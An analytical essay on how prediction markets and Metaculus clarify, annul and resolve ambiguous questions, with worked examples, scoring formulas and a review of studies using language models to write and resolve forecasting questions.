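Metaculus decides mainly by fairness to forecasters, since a note that significantly changes a question's meaning can hurt the scores of people who relied on the old one. It considers a clarification most appropriate in three situations:

- The question opened recently, so people can update their forecasts with almost no effect on their scores.
- The criteria contradict each other.
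- The note adds detail where there was none, without substantially changing the meaning.

The AI break-in question leaves open whether private files left online without a password count. If a forecaster points this out in the first week and an administrator adds that they do, hardly anyone is worse off. But suppose the administrator adds the same sentence in November 2027, days after an agent has read such files, when no other break-in has occurred. The addition then resolves the question as yes, and everyone who gave a low probability because they assumed such files didn't count gets a bad score.

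Metaculus wants people to report such problems early. If nobody mentioned a fault while the question was open, the site asks for stronger evidence from anyone who complains after it has closed or resolved. Traders on a market can have the opposite incentive, as one trader explains in the comments on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by the Manifold user dreev. Someone who thinks a price is wrong because others have misread the question could ask its author what was meant. But the author answers in public, and somebody else may trade on the answer first, so it can be more profitable to bet and keep quiet.

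### Who officially leads Venezuela

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, who was then jailed in New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Kalshi offered one contract on who would "officially" lead Venezuela on June 1 and another on who would lead it at the end of the year.

Most traders assumed that Rodríguez now held the position, as did Kalshi's news site. In January, Kalshi (2026) reported that the year-end market gave her a 54% chance of "lasting until at least the end of 2026". Solflare's *Who will lead Venezuela at the end of 2026?*, a copy of that contract from before the clarification, had Rodríguez at 73% and Maduro at 12%.

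The rules, which appear in full in Robinhood's *Who will lead Venezuela at the end of 2026?*, were about formal status. A person "officially holds" the position of head of state if any one of three tests is met:

- The person has been formally appointed and sworn in.
- Official directories or equivalent sources list the person as head of state.
- The person is actively serving with full authority, and not in an acting or interim capacity unless the contract specifies otherwise.

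On March 16, a trader called lk6969 wrote on Kalshi's Discord forum about a "serious mispricing opportunity", according to Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*. The next day, the trader told a Kalshi team member that it was unclear who met the criteria. About four weeks later, on April 15, Kalshi published a clarification saying that Maduro would win if the contracts expired that day.

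Kalshi reasoned that Maduro met the first two tests. He had been sworn in for his current term on January 10, 2025. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had affirmed him as constitutional president and ordered Rodríguez to serve in an acting capacity. The National Assembly, the defence ministry, the presidency's website and Rodríguez herself still identified him as president. His detention did not end his term, although a resignation, a formal removal or the formal designation of a successor could change the answer.

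Maduro's contracts surged and Rodríguez's crashed. Aharon Diveroli, an investment professional who lost money on Rodríguez, told the newspaper that the decision was "against logic". More generally, critics say clarifications often change the rules of a bet when money is already at stake. Kalshi replied that it had clarified the contract because users asked how to interpret it, and that it reviews such cases only under its existing rules. It also argued that traders can't profit from reporting an ambiguity, because they have "no way of predicting the outcome of a clarification".

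Kalshi's reading of the text is the better one, but it has a weak point. The exclusion of acting and interim leaders appears only in the third test, yet Kalshi's note cites it to rule Rodríguez out altogether. Someone holding her contracts could argue that she met the first test because she too had been appointed and sworn in. But she took office as interim president, and if that were enough, Maduro would still meet the same test, so the argument leads to two official leaders rather than a win for her.

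The defence about prediction is less convincing. A trader who buys Maduro at 15 cents doesn't need to know what Kalshi will decide. The trade is profitable on average if Maduro has more than a 15% chance of winning. The more strictly Kalshi follows its existing rules, the easier it is for a careful reader to predict its clarifications. There is nothing wrong with making money by reading the rules closely, but Kalshi can't claim both that its decisions follow from the rules and that nobody could predict them.

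The timing of Kalshi's note is harder to defend than its reading of the contracts. They had been open for about three months, so the note fails Metaculus' condition about recent questions. The note changed most traders' understanding of the text, though arguably not the text's meaning. Kalshi could have told traders in March that the question was under review. Saying nothing until June would have been even worse, since people would have kept buying Rodríguez. The note did at least come before the date in the contract, whereas Polymarket's note on the Strategy sale came after the date in its contract.

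People who saw only the price were also misled. Prediction Hunt's *Maduro Hits 60% to Lead Venezuela From a U.S. Prison Cell* (2026), an article on an odds-comparison site, reported that Maduro's chance in the year-end markets had risen from 18% to 60% in three days. It suggested that traders had changed how they read the criteria, but didn't mention the clarification and concluded that the rise looked like "a collective misread of the question being asked". In Kalshi's case, the traders had read the question correctly. Months later, in November, *Jailed Maduro Hits 92% in Venezuela Market* (Santos, 2026) reported the price on Polymarket's version and still described the reason for it as unclear.

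Someone who wants to know who will run the country needs a different contract. Kalshi has one. ClearMarket, a site that compiles market rules, lists it as a question about who will "de facto" hold the position. Offering two contracts from the start would have separated the two interpretations before anyone lost money on the difference. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has since proposed rules under which "settlement ambiguity" could be a reason to prohibit a contract.

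### Ambiguous or annulled

Until April 2023, Metaculus had only one label, "ambiguous", for questions it could not otherwise resolve. It now resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording is not. Forecasters get no score in either case.

A question about the missing US unemployment rate for October 2025 would fit Metaculus's descriptions of both an ambiguous resolution and an annulment. Metaculus lists a missing data source as a reason for an ambiguous resolution, but it also says it may annul a question based on the wrong assumption that an organisation would provide information.

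Metaculus gives three common causes of annulment, and examples of all three can be found on other sites too.

**The question is underspecified.** The criteria don't cover the outcome that occurred. A commenter on dreev's essay recalls a dispute over "by" and "at" in a Manifold market on whether Google's search engine would include a chatbot. If Google added a chatbot in March and removed it in May, it would have had one *by* June but not *at* the start of June. Metaculus doesn't annul every such question, because sometimes one interpretation clearly fits the text best.

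**Events subvert an assumption.** Metaculus resolved the question about Facebook's news feed as ambiguous, but annulment would fit its present definitions better, because the facts were clear and the question wrongly assumed that the feature did not exist yet. A Manifold market on whether a horse called Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby assumed that he would run, but he was withdrawn on the morning of the race. One commenter thought the market should be annulled, as is customary in horse betting, because most people would have taken the question to be whether Forte would win if he ran. Another thought the answer was clearly No.

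The two rules lead to different forecasts. Suppose Forte had an 80% chance of running and a 25% chance of winning if he ran. The right forecast is 20% if a withdrawal means No, and 25% if it annuls the market. Both are sensible questions, but a forecaster has to know which one the author is asking, so the criteria should include the rule for annulment.

**The outcomes are imbalanced.** Some questions have a clear way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No, so they can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. A Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election had a similar problem. Its format required exactly one of the listed candidates to win. After Joe Biden withdrew, nobody could add Kamala Harris, so the moderators decided to annul the market only if she won and changed the title to reflect this. If Donald Trump and Harris were the only people with a chance, Trump's price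 should have gone to 100%, however close the race was.

Metaculus also annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?*, which had attracted 185 forecasters. Their combined estimate was August 2032. Whatever the reason, the title leaves the criteria to settle which humans the program has to beat, on how many questions, and whether it must beat their combined forecast or only a typical user. The annulled question's page lists narrower questions. One asks whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, and forecasters give that a 98% chance. Another asks when language models will beat superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on ForecastBench, and the estimate is February 2028, though from only ten forecasters. Some of the gap between these dates and 2032 may reflect older forecasts, but some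 probably reflects different ideas of what "better than humans" requires.

Annulment can also remove the questions that people cared about most. A reader of Astral Codex Ten was especially disappointed to lose a favourite question from the 2025 contest, about an AI placing an order at Starbucks. The reader took it as a lesson in how hard it is to write all the necessary exceptions.

### How selective annulment changes the best forecast

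Annulling a question wastes the effort people put into forecasting it. Annulment does more damage when it is more likely after one outcome than after the other, because forecasters can then improve their scores by reporting a probability they don't believe.

Take 100 questions on events that each have a 10% chance of happening. About 10 events happen, and those questions resolve Yes. Of the other 90, suppose the platform annuls half. It then scores 55 questions, of which 10 resolved Yes, so the forecast with the best expected score is

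0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%.

A forecaster who honestly says 10% averages a Brier score of about 0.155 on the scored questions, while one who says 18% averages about 0.149. The honest forecaster also looks badly calibrated, because events they put at 10% appear to happen 18% of the time.

In general, let *p* be the chance that the event happens, *a* the share of Yes outcomes that the platform annuls, and *b* the share of No outcomes that it annuls. The best-scoring forecast is

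*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and *q* equals *p*. A platform could annul half of all its questions without distorting a single forecast, provided it did so equally often after both outcomes. With a 10% event and no annulment after Yes, the effect grows as follows:

| Share of No outcomes annulled | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|
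| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% |

Occasional one-sided annulments therefore do little harm, but the harm becomes severe as more No outcomes are annulled. The last row shows the imbalanced question, which can only resolve Yes or be annulled. Forecasters who know this should all say 100%, whatever they believe about the event. Metaculus can avoid rewarding them by annulling such a question regardless of what happens. If it waited to see whether the answer was Yes, forecasters would have a reason to say 100%.

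The same arithmetic applies to a market that refunds traders. A trader who buys a Yes contract for *c* dollars gains 1 − *c* if the event happens, loses *c* if the market resolves No, and breaks even if it is annulled. If the event has a 10% chance of happening and half of the No outcomes are annulled, the trader breaks even on average when 0.10(1 − *c*) = 0.45*c*, so the price is again about 18 cents.

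This effect is sometimes useful. Metaculus has paired questions of the form "If A happens, will B happen?" and "If A does not happen, will B happen?", and it annuls the one whose condition turns out to be false. The best forecast on the remaining question is the probability of B given what happened to A, which is what the pair is meant to measure.

Annulment is less useful when the forecast affects whether the question is annulled. In dreev's example, someone opens a market on whether they would be glad to have bought a virtual reality headset, and promises to annul it if they decide not to buy one because of the market price. A trader who puts the chance at 10% has little reason to bet No. If the market price falls, the creator doesn't buy the headset and the trader only gets a refund. If the market price recovers and the creator buys the headset and likes it, the trader loses. The market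 price therefore stays too high, and the creator may buy something that the traders expected them to regret.

### Annulling on request

dreev argues that annulment should be a last resort, although losing traders often ask for it and a refund can look like a harmless compromise. On Manifold, an annulment reverses every trade, so it also takes back the profits of people who correctly predicted a price movement and sold long before the dispute. If traders think this is at all likely, they have less reason to do the research that makes prices accurate.

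Annulment also gives question authors a way to cheat. Someone could create a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bet heavily on Yes. If aliens arrive, the author wins the bet. If they don't, the author can dispute whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials and suggest that refunding everyone would be fairest. The people who bet on No would then get back only their stakes, despite having taken a real risk.

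An ordinary trader can try the same thing. One commenter describes a bettor who notices an ambiguity, buys the cheaper side without asking, and plans to demand an annulment if the author rules the other way. If the bettor pays 20 cents for a contract, a favourable ruling brings a profit of 80 cents and an annulment returns the 20 cents, so the bettor risks nothing if the demand always succeeds. The traders who bought Maduro contracts on Kalshi before the clarification ran a greater risk, because a ruling for Rodríguez would have cost them most of what they paid.

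For these reasons dreev treats lobbying for an annulment as evidence against granting one. The essay suggests asking whether the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the event turned out. If so, annulling may be the least unfair choice. The formula supports this test, since *a* and *b* are equal when the ambiguity is equally likely after Yes and No. But the test can be hard to apply to a single dispute, because the resolver has seen only one outcome and has to imagine what people would have argued about after the other.

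dreev does allow exceptions. An author can annul a question that was never about a prediction, such as "Is Trump good?", or one whose criteria provided for annulment in advance. The essay also accepts annulment after an error that makes every answer unfair to somebody, for instance when an author has changed the criteria after people had bet. The advance provision is fair because traders could take it into account, but it can still change the best forecast, as it did with the horse.

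### Resolving to a percentage

If an event partly happened, Manifold lets the author resolve the question to a percentage rather than Yes or No. At 75%, a Yes contract pays three quarters of its full value and a No contract pays one quarter. If a site that uses the Brier score did the same, a forecaster at 70% would score (0.70 − 0.75)² = 0.0025, compared with 0.09 for a Yes or 0.49 for a No. Two people who had read the question differently would both avoid the worst result.

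The difficulty is choosing the number. "Three quarters true" has a natural meaning if someone promised to visit four cities and reached three, but its meaning is much less clear if the dispute is over whether an outfit was a suit. Partial resolution also makes prices harder to interpret, because a price of 50 cents might mean that the event has an even chance of happening, or that everyone knows what will happen and expects the author to call it half true.

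Kalshi has used the market price to avoid choosing a number itself. It did so for Cardi B's halftime appearance, and DL News reports that it settled its Khamenei contract at a price based on the last trade. But the last price may reflect guesses about the settlement as well as about the event, and traders who expect this method can profit by moving the price. dreev sees this danger in the headset market, where resolving to the market price would remove the bias that annulment creates. Someone with enough money could bet No until the price reached 1%. The author then wouldn't buy the headset, and the market would resolve at 1%. dreev considers this too risky to exploit in practice, because the author might buy the headset anyway and like it.

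A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can only resolve as Yes, No or ambiguous, or be annulled, so an outcome that partly meets the criteria has to go into one of those four categories.

### Correcting an answer later

Metaculus may also re-resolve a question, replacing an official answer that it later finds was wrong "given the information available at the time". This condition excludes most later discoveries. Suppose an administrator misreads a published unemployment rate of 4.9% as 5.0% and resolves the question for June 2027 as Yes. Metaculus could change that answer because the correct figure was available. If the Bureau instead published 5.0% and revised it to 4.9% a year later, the Yes would stand, because the criteria use the first published figure.

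If an agent breaks into a company in December 2027 and nobody discloses it until 2029, the AI break-in question will already have resolved No, because no public statement appeared by June 30, 2028. That answer was correct under the criteria, so there is no reason to re-resolve the question, even though the break-in happened. Someone who later uses the result to study how often AI agents break into other people's systems would count a No for a year in which an agent did so.

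## Using language models to write, check and resolve questions

An expert forecaster who carefully resolved 100 questions for a recent study took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. That is too slow for researchers who want to test AI forecasters on thousands of questions. Question templates based on data series leave out most one-off events. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, describe a system in which AI agents write, check and resolve questions.

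### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The system's starting texts, called seeds, were 2,000 news articles from around the world and 500 explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. Without seeds, the models tended to repeat themselves or suggest topics too broad for a precise question.

For each seed, an agent with web search proposed up to seven draft questions, 14,073 in all. In earlier trials without search, models invented resolution sources and based questions on outdated information, for example asking whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026.

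Another agent then rewrote each draft as a full question that would resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Its instructions resemble the drafting rules for human authors, including a limit of about ten minutes for finding the answer. They also suggest replacing a broad event with a specific part of it. For example, the agent might ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, rather than whether they will go to war, because "missile" is easier to define than "war".

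This makes a question easier to resolve, but the question may no longer capture the intent, since a war could begin with a blockade. The instructions call faithfulness to the draft "desirable" but put quality first, and they tell the agent to change numerical thresholds if that makes the outcome less certain. That is reasonable in a test of forecasting skill, where nobody needs the answer to a particular question. But someone who wanted to know about a war could end up with a well-written question about something else, and the study's measurements would not detect the mismatch.

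Four more agents examined each question:

- One judged whether research and good judgement would improve a forecast.
- One looked for ambiguity.
- One judged whether an AI agent would be able to resolve the question.
- One made a quick forecast, so that the researchers could remove questions with nearly certain answers. They kept these in the end because there were so few.

The ambiguity check covers undefined terms, missing time zones, the difference between "at least 50%" and "more than 50%", and technicalities that could defeat the spirit of the question. The agent then imagines ten people looking at the question and its source, and answers "will they all broadly agree on the outcome?" with a number from 0 to 100 before giving an overall rating. This is close to Metaculus' standard for a good question, except that the ten readers are imaginary. If the agent overlooks a second reading,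 it probably won't imagine a reader who notices it.

A question passed only if it was rated "great", the top rating, for both quality and ambiguity, and "very certainly yes" for resolvability, meaning an agent had a better than 95% chance of being able to resolve it. A program then grouped similar questions and a model removed duplicates, leaving 1,499, about 11% of the drafts. Bosse and colleagues resolved only these, so the study doesn't show how many of the rejected questions would have failed or how much each check helped.

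The surviving questions cover far more than a template could. They ask, for instance, whether Bulgaria would have at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft in the country by the end of the year, and whether the tennis player Coco Gauff would be named WTA Player of the Year. Outside forecasters rated 149 of them. They accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper gives 122 as the number accepted, but this is a misprint, since both its percentage, 75.2%, and the total of 149 require 112.)

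### Resolving them, and checking the resolver

In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question. Two had the same instructions and the third had a different version of them. If the three disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The agents had instructions to interpret the criteria very literally and to write a justification that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question and was looking for a loophole.

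The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of them gave the same answer in these disagreements, Opus chose that answer 74% of the time. Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none.

The expert's 100 questions were a random sample of the 1,499. Comparing the two sets of answers revealed four errors by the system: one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and a failure to annul two of the three questions that the expert annulled. For one of those three, the US government shutdown had stopped collection of the necessary data. For the other two, the permitted sources didn't publish the data, which the resolvability check should have detected.

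To estimate the rates for all 1,499 questions, Bosse and colleagues assumed that every possible rate was equally likely before the check. If *k* of *n* checked questions then turn out to have a fault, the average estimate of the fault rate is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Three annulments in 100 give (3 + 1)/102, or 3.9%, and four errors give (4 + 1)/102, or 4.9%.

Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% with an annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system writes better questions. But the 95% interval around their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes 8%, so the sample doesn't establish the advantage. It is still evidence for it, since under the same assumption the chance that the true rate is above 8% is only about 3.5%. However, the system's questions all resolved within about three months of being written, so their sources had less time to disappear than those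 for a question that stays open for years.

The 4.9% error rate has an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. It applies to questions chosen partly because an agent had judged them easy for an agent to resolve. Questions that people write without thinking of an AI resolver would probably produce more errors.

The system also seems to have annulled far too few questions. If 3% of the 1,499 needed annulling, as in the sample, it should have annulled about 45, or about 16 at the bottom of the interval, 1.1%. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. The instructions may also have contributed, because the published version asks for YES or NO and leaves any reasons for annulment to a separate section on weaknesses. An agent told to choose between two answers will usually choose one, although the researchers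 varied the wording slightly and Opus evidently could annul.

To test the questions further, Bosse and colleagues had several models forecast them. Stronger models did better, with Brier scores from 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving every question the same 29% chance of Yes would have scored about 0.21. This suggests that forecasting skill improves scores on these questions, but Gemini 3 Pro also supplied most of the official answers, so misreading a question the same way both times would have improved its score.

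### Proving that something did not happen

About 70% of the questions resolved No, and a No often requires evidence that something did not happen. Such evidence is easy to find for a US attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported. It is much harder to find for whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its list under particular orders. The Gemini agents resolved that question incorrectly. A reliable answer required checking the list itself, because a lack of search results about such additions did not show that there had been none.

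Agents were generally poor at using databases. They had trouble with forms, search boxes, pages that load data only after a click, and figures inside long PDF files. They could often find the same information elsewhere, but they sometimes misread the secondary source.

Results also depended on the model. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any road safety grants for the 2025 fiscal year on certain web pages between October 15 and December 31. Gemini 3 Pro resolved the question using the current page, which had a "last updated" date within the period. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either correctly concluded that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right dates in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

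The AI break-in question would be hard for an agent of this kind to resolve, because it resolves No only if nobody has published a qualifying confirmation. The press would probably report a major case, but a sentence deep in a developer's PDF safety report would also count. An author who expects an AI resolver could require the confirmation to appear on one of several named pages. That would make the search manageable, but the answer would then depend more on where organisations publish.

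Similar errors appear in Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis that tested three language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions with known answers. For each question, all three models received the same search results, with up to ten sources, and had to answer Yes or No. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would exceed 6,699.99 before 2026. The index had passed that level, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered No. They also answered No when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the articles mentioned that he had. In both cases the models should have answered that the evidence was missing, but the format did not allow it.

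### Agreement between models

Combining the three models by majority vote helped very little, raising accuracy from 82.4% for the best model to 82.9%. Answering No every time would have scored 59%. The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek V3 was wrong, for example, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

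Disagreement was more useful as a warning. Kota grouped the questions by whether the models agreed and by whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.9% correct (563 questions) | 75.4% correct (415) |
| Two against one | 56.5% correct (46) | 58.2% correct (165) |

A platform could therefore let the models resolve the 563 questions in the first cell, 47% of the total, and send the rest to people. About 12 of the models' answers would still be wrong, and their votes and confidence would not show which ones. FutureSearch's system can also miss errors like these, because the tiebreaker runs only when the Gemini agents disagree.

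The models were less accurate, at 76.1%, in the thesis's experiment with debate, where they could read one another's reasoning and reconsider. Most of the gap must have existed before they saw each other's answers, because they then changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. When all three agreed before the debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the experiment without debate. These figures contradict Kota's explanation that debate made the models worse because confident but mistaken models persuaded the others. The cause of the gap is unclear. The thesis is also inconsistent about whether the third model was GPT-5 nano or GPT-4o.

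### Disputed markets

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web search on a harder set of 259 Polymarket markets that had resolved after at least one dispute. They told the models to use only information from before the final decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the official answer in 89.6% of cases, and the worst in 71.4%.

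A model that matches the official answer may still be wrong, especially when some of UMA's voters have bet on the result. In the market on Zelenskyy's suit, a model that followed the rules and answered Yes would have been marked wrong. Some of the 259 markets may also have been easy. A market that is disputed only once may never reach a vote, and Wen and colleagues' example of a typical history contains only one dispute.

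The models were poor at predicting disputes from the rules. On a test set with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%, which is worse than guessing. The best model caught about a third of the disputed markets but also flagged a fifth of the others. Since about 0.4% of the Polymarket markets in the data had been disputed, roughly one in 150 of the best model's warnings would be correct in normal use.

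The experiment doesn't justify Wen and colleagues' inference that clear wording plays no decisive role in whether a dispute occurs. A dispute usually needs both a gap in the rules and an outcome that falls into it, so many of the undisputed markets may have had gaps that never mattered. A model can also miss a gap, as the writer of the ceasefire rules did. An ambiguity check that flags many questions can still help a question writer, because fixing a gap doesn't require knowing whether events would have exposed it.

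### AI resolvers on the platforms

Kalshi uses a model before and after trading. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* describes Harrison, an agent based on Claude that looks for ambiguous wording in draft contracts and recommends one of more than 500 templates. Finished contracts wait an hour or two before opening, and users can earn a bounty for finding flaws. To resolve a market, one employee enters the outcome, a second decides independently, and Harrison checks whether both match its own answer. Harder cases get further review. This process resembles Kota's plan for routing questions, except that people supply two of the three answers. The account comes from a Kalshi cofounder and gives no error rates.

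An earlier Kalshi contract asked whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the contract as No. A check of question wording needs to find this kind of problem, but one that looks only for undefined terms could easily miss it. The problem becomes obvious only when someone reads the wording aloud, because many people pronounce the abbreviation "Bros" as "Brothers".

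UMA has experimented more cautiously. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth* reports that its first AI agent had trouble collecting information from the web. A later one, the Optimistic Truth Bot, ran alongside the people who propose answers on Polymarket. UMA published the bot's recommendations on X but did not submit them as official proposals. Kota reports that the bot costs about half a cent per question and can answer "Too Early" when there isn't enough evidence. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another.

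Part of the bot compares its answers with Polymarket's prices, which helps catch gross errors. But in a dispute over wording, the price reflects how traders expect the market to resolve, so using it can favour the more popular reading over the better one. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* announces a resolver for subjective questions that would also combine AI models with trading data. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes the company's earlier test of a model on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. According to Kota, the model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones. Every market in the test had more than $100,000 in trading, so there was probably more reporting on these events than on most.

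*When prediction markets fail*, published by the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, makes the more radical proposal that a language model judge the outcome. A platform would choose the model and its instructions when it creates a contract and record both on a blockchain, so that nobody could change them later. Traders could then test the model on difficult cases before they bet. In the ceasefire market, they could have asked it whether a truce with the Lebanese government would count. Traders normally can't test a named human judge or a vote of token holders in this way.

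Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the answer would be useful only if the judge gave the same one later. In the FutureSearch study, the two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions, or 4.7%. A platform could remove some of that variation by turning off the randomness in how a model generates text. It could also give every run the same documents, as Kota did, but someone would have to choose them.

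According to ForkLog's summary of the proposal, the model might also misread an article or invent a fact, and someone could pay to place a false story in a major news outlet. Choosing the model in advance might make such a story more effective, because the person placing it could first test different versions on that model.

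## Measuring how often criteria fail and what that does to a forecast

Published failure rates for resolution criteria range from 0.2% to about 8%, and one forecaster guesses 33% for questions about AI. The figures differ mostly because people counted different things.

### What the available figures count

The 8% is Metaculus' annulment rate, which Bosse and colleagues used as a benchmark. Polymarket's 0.2% covers only contracts that reach a UMA vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) used blockchain records up to November 30, 2025 to count the disputes that come before a vote. People had disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed answers, or 1.0%. Most of these disputes only led to a new request for an answer. In 253 cases, someone disputed an answer to the new request as well, which normally leads to a vote. That is 0.16% of all proposals, so Polymarket's figure looks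 about right, but the rate for all disputes is about six times as high.

A count of disputes still leaves out faults that somebody caught in time. In the same records, creators had clarified 1,350 of their 185,550 questions (0.7%) at least once, and The Wall Street Journal reports that Polymarket routinely issues clarifications to avert disputes.

Some disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too early or got a fact wrong, not because of the wording. A market's format can also force an answer that doesn't match events, whether or not anyone disputes it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of Polymarket's market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won, but the market could pay out on only one of them.

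The 33%, by contrast, comes from a comment on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter guessed that a third of Metaculus' AI questions, and two thirds of Manifold's, were ambiguous enough to shift the commenter's own probability by more than 10%. For example, most questions about AI benchmarks don't state whether a model may search the web, or answer many times and submit the most common answer. The same commenter put the share of contentious markets on Polymarket below 5%, and another put it between 0.3% and 1%.

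### Why the rates can't be compared

A dispute rate depends heavily on how a platform divides its subjects into contracts. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the Polymarket record by nine months, to the end of August 2026. If its dataset covers the same kinds of contract as Nechepurenko's, subtracting Nechepurenko's totals from its totals gives a rough dispute rate for those nine months.

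| Period | Proposed answers | Disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2025 | 159,447 | 1,604 | 1.01% |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | 1,964,017 | 2,730 | 0.14% |
| Whole period | 2,123,464 | 4,334 | 0.20% |

The dispute rate fell by a factor of about seven, although there were more disputes in those nine months than in all the years before. The biggest change was in the number of proposed answers, which was twelve times the earlier total. Someone could cite the lower rate to argue that Polymarket's wording had improved, or the higher count to argue that disputes were getting out of hand.

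Many contracts are near-copies. The 76 inflation contracts that Jia and colleagues studied covered only 15 monthly figures, with a separate contract for each range a figure might fall in. Polymarket also split the 2024 US presidential election into a contract for each candidate. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of 2.37 million Polymarket markets, groups contracts into "deadline ladders", which are sets of contracts on whether the same event will happen by different dates, like those on the Israel–Hezbollah ceasefire. Contracts are also spread unevenly across subjects. Of those in the five largest topics that Jia and colleagues list, 87% were about sports or crypto and 7% about politics.

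Suppose a platform asks about 100 events, with one contract each, and people dispute one contract. The failure rate is 1%. If the platform splits each of the other 99 events into ten contracts, the rate drops to 1 in 991, or about 0.1%, even though the rules are no better. If it also splits the disputed event and people dispute all ten of those contracts, the rate returns to 1%.

Conditional questions can raise the annulment rate on Metaculus, because they come in pairs and the site annuls one of each pair by design. Suppose the site annuls 80 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of the 1,000 form 50 conditional pairs. The annulment rate is 8%, but 50 of the annulments are deliberate. Only 30 of the 900 ordinary questions failed, or 3.3%. How much Metaculus's actual 8% rate reflects bad wording therefore depends on whether it includes conditional pairs.

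Counts of annulments and disputes also miss ambiguities that events never expose. If each of 1,000 questions has a gap in its rules, and each gap has a 2% chance of mattering, about 20 questions will be annulled or disputed. The measured failure rate will be about 2%, even though every question is faulty. The LessWrong user was guessing at the share of questions with a serious gap, which should be much higher than the share that are annulled or disputed.

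A new count from Metaculus data could settle some of this, but it would need to include the annulled questions and label the conditional ones. At least one public copy of the site's questions can't supply the annulment rate, because it records every answer as 0 or 1. Counting by hand is feasible. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gathered data on all 259 questions in the site's AI categories to test whether forecasters had expected too much progress. In a sample of that size, an annulment rate of 8% would mean about 21 annulled questions, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

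### A wording error that no dispute would reveal

None of these rates is designed to detect unnoticed mismatches. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind ForecastBench, provides an example. The institute gave LEAP, its panel of people with expertise in AI, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Its report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. A footnote said the question was about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose it.

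These are three different questions. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of the panel is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%.

The institute scores answers by squared error, so 36% is the expert's best answer. (If it used the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.) The calculation also works in reverse. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would think that rapid progress had a chance of only

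(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 4%.

The published figure could therefore be far from what the experts believed about AI. It is also unclear whether they all answered the same question. The scenarios and the question took up three and a half pages, and one panellist, an experienced forecaster, later admitted misreading the question. It should still be easy to resolve, because in 2030 the institute can ask the panel and count the answers.

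The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error. It had a sensible reason for the wording. It wanted to be able to score the experts even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest. It also noted that other evidence supported its main findings. But it could have asked each expert for two numbers, their own probability of rapid progress and the share of the panel they expected to choose it. Most readers of the report wanted to know the first number, though only the second can be scored.

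### A probability that answers neither reading

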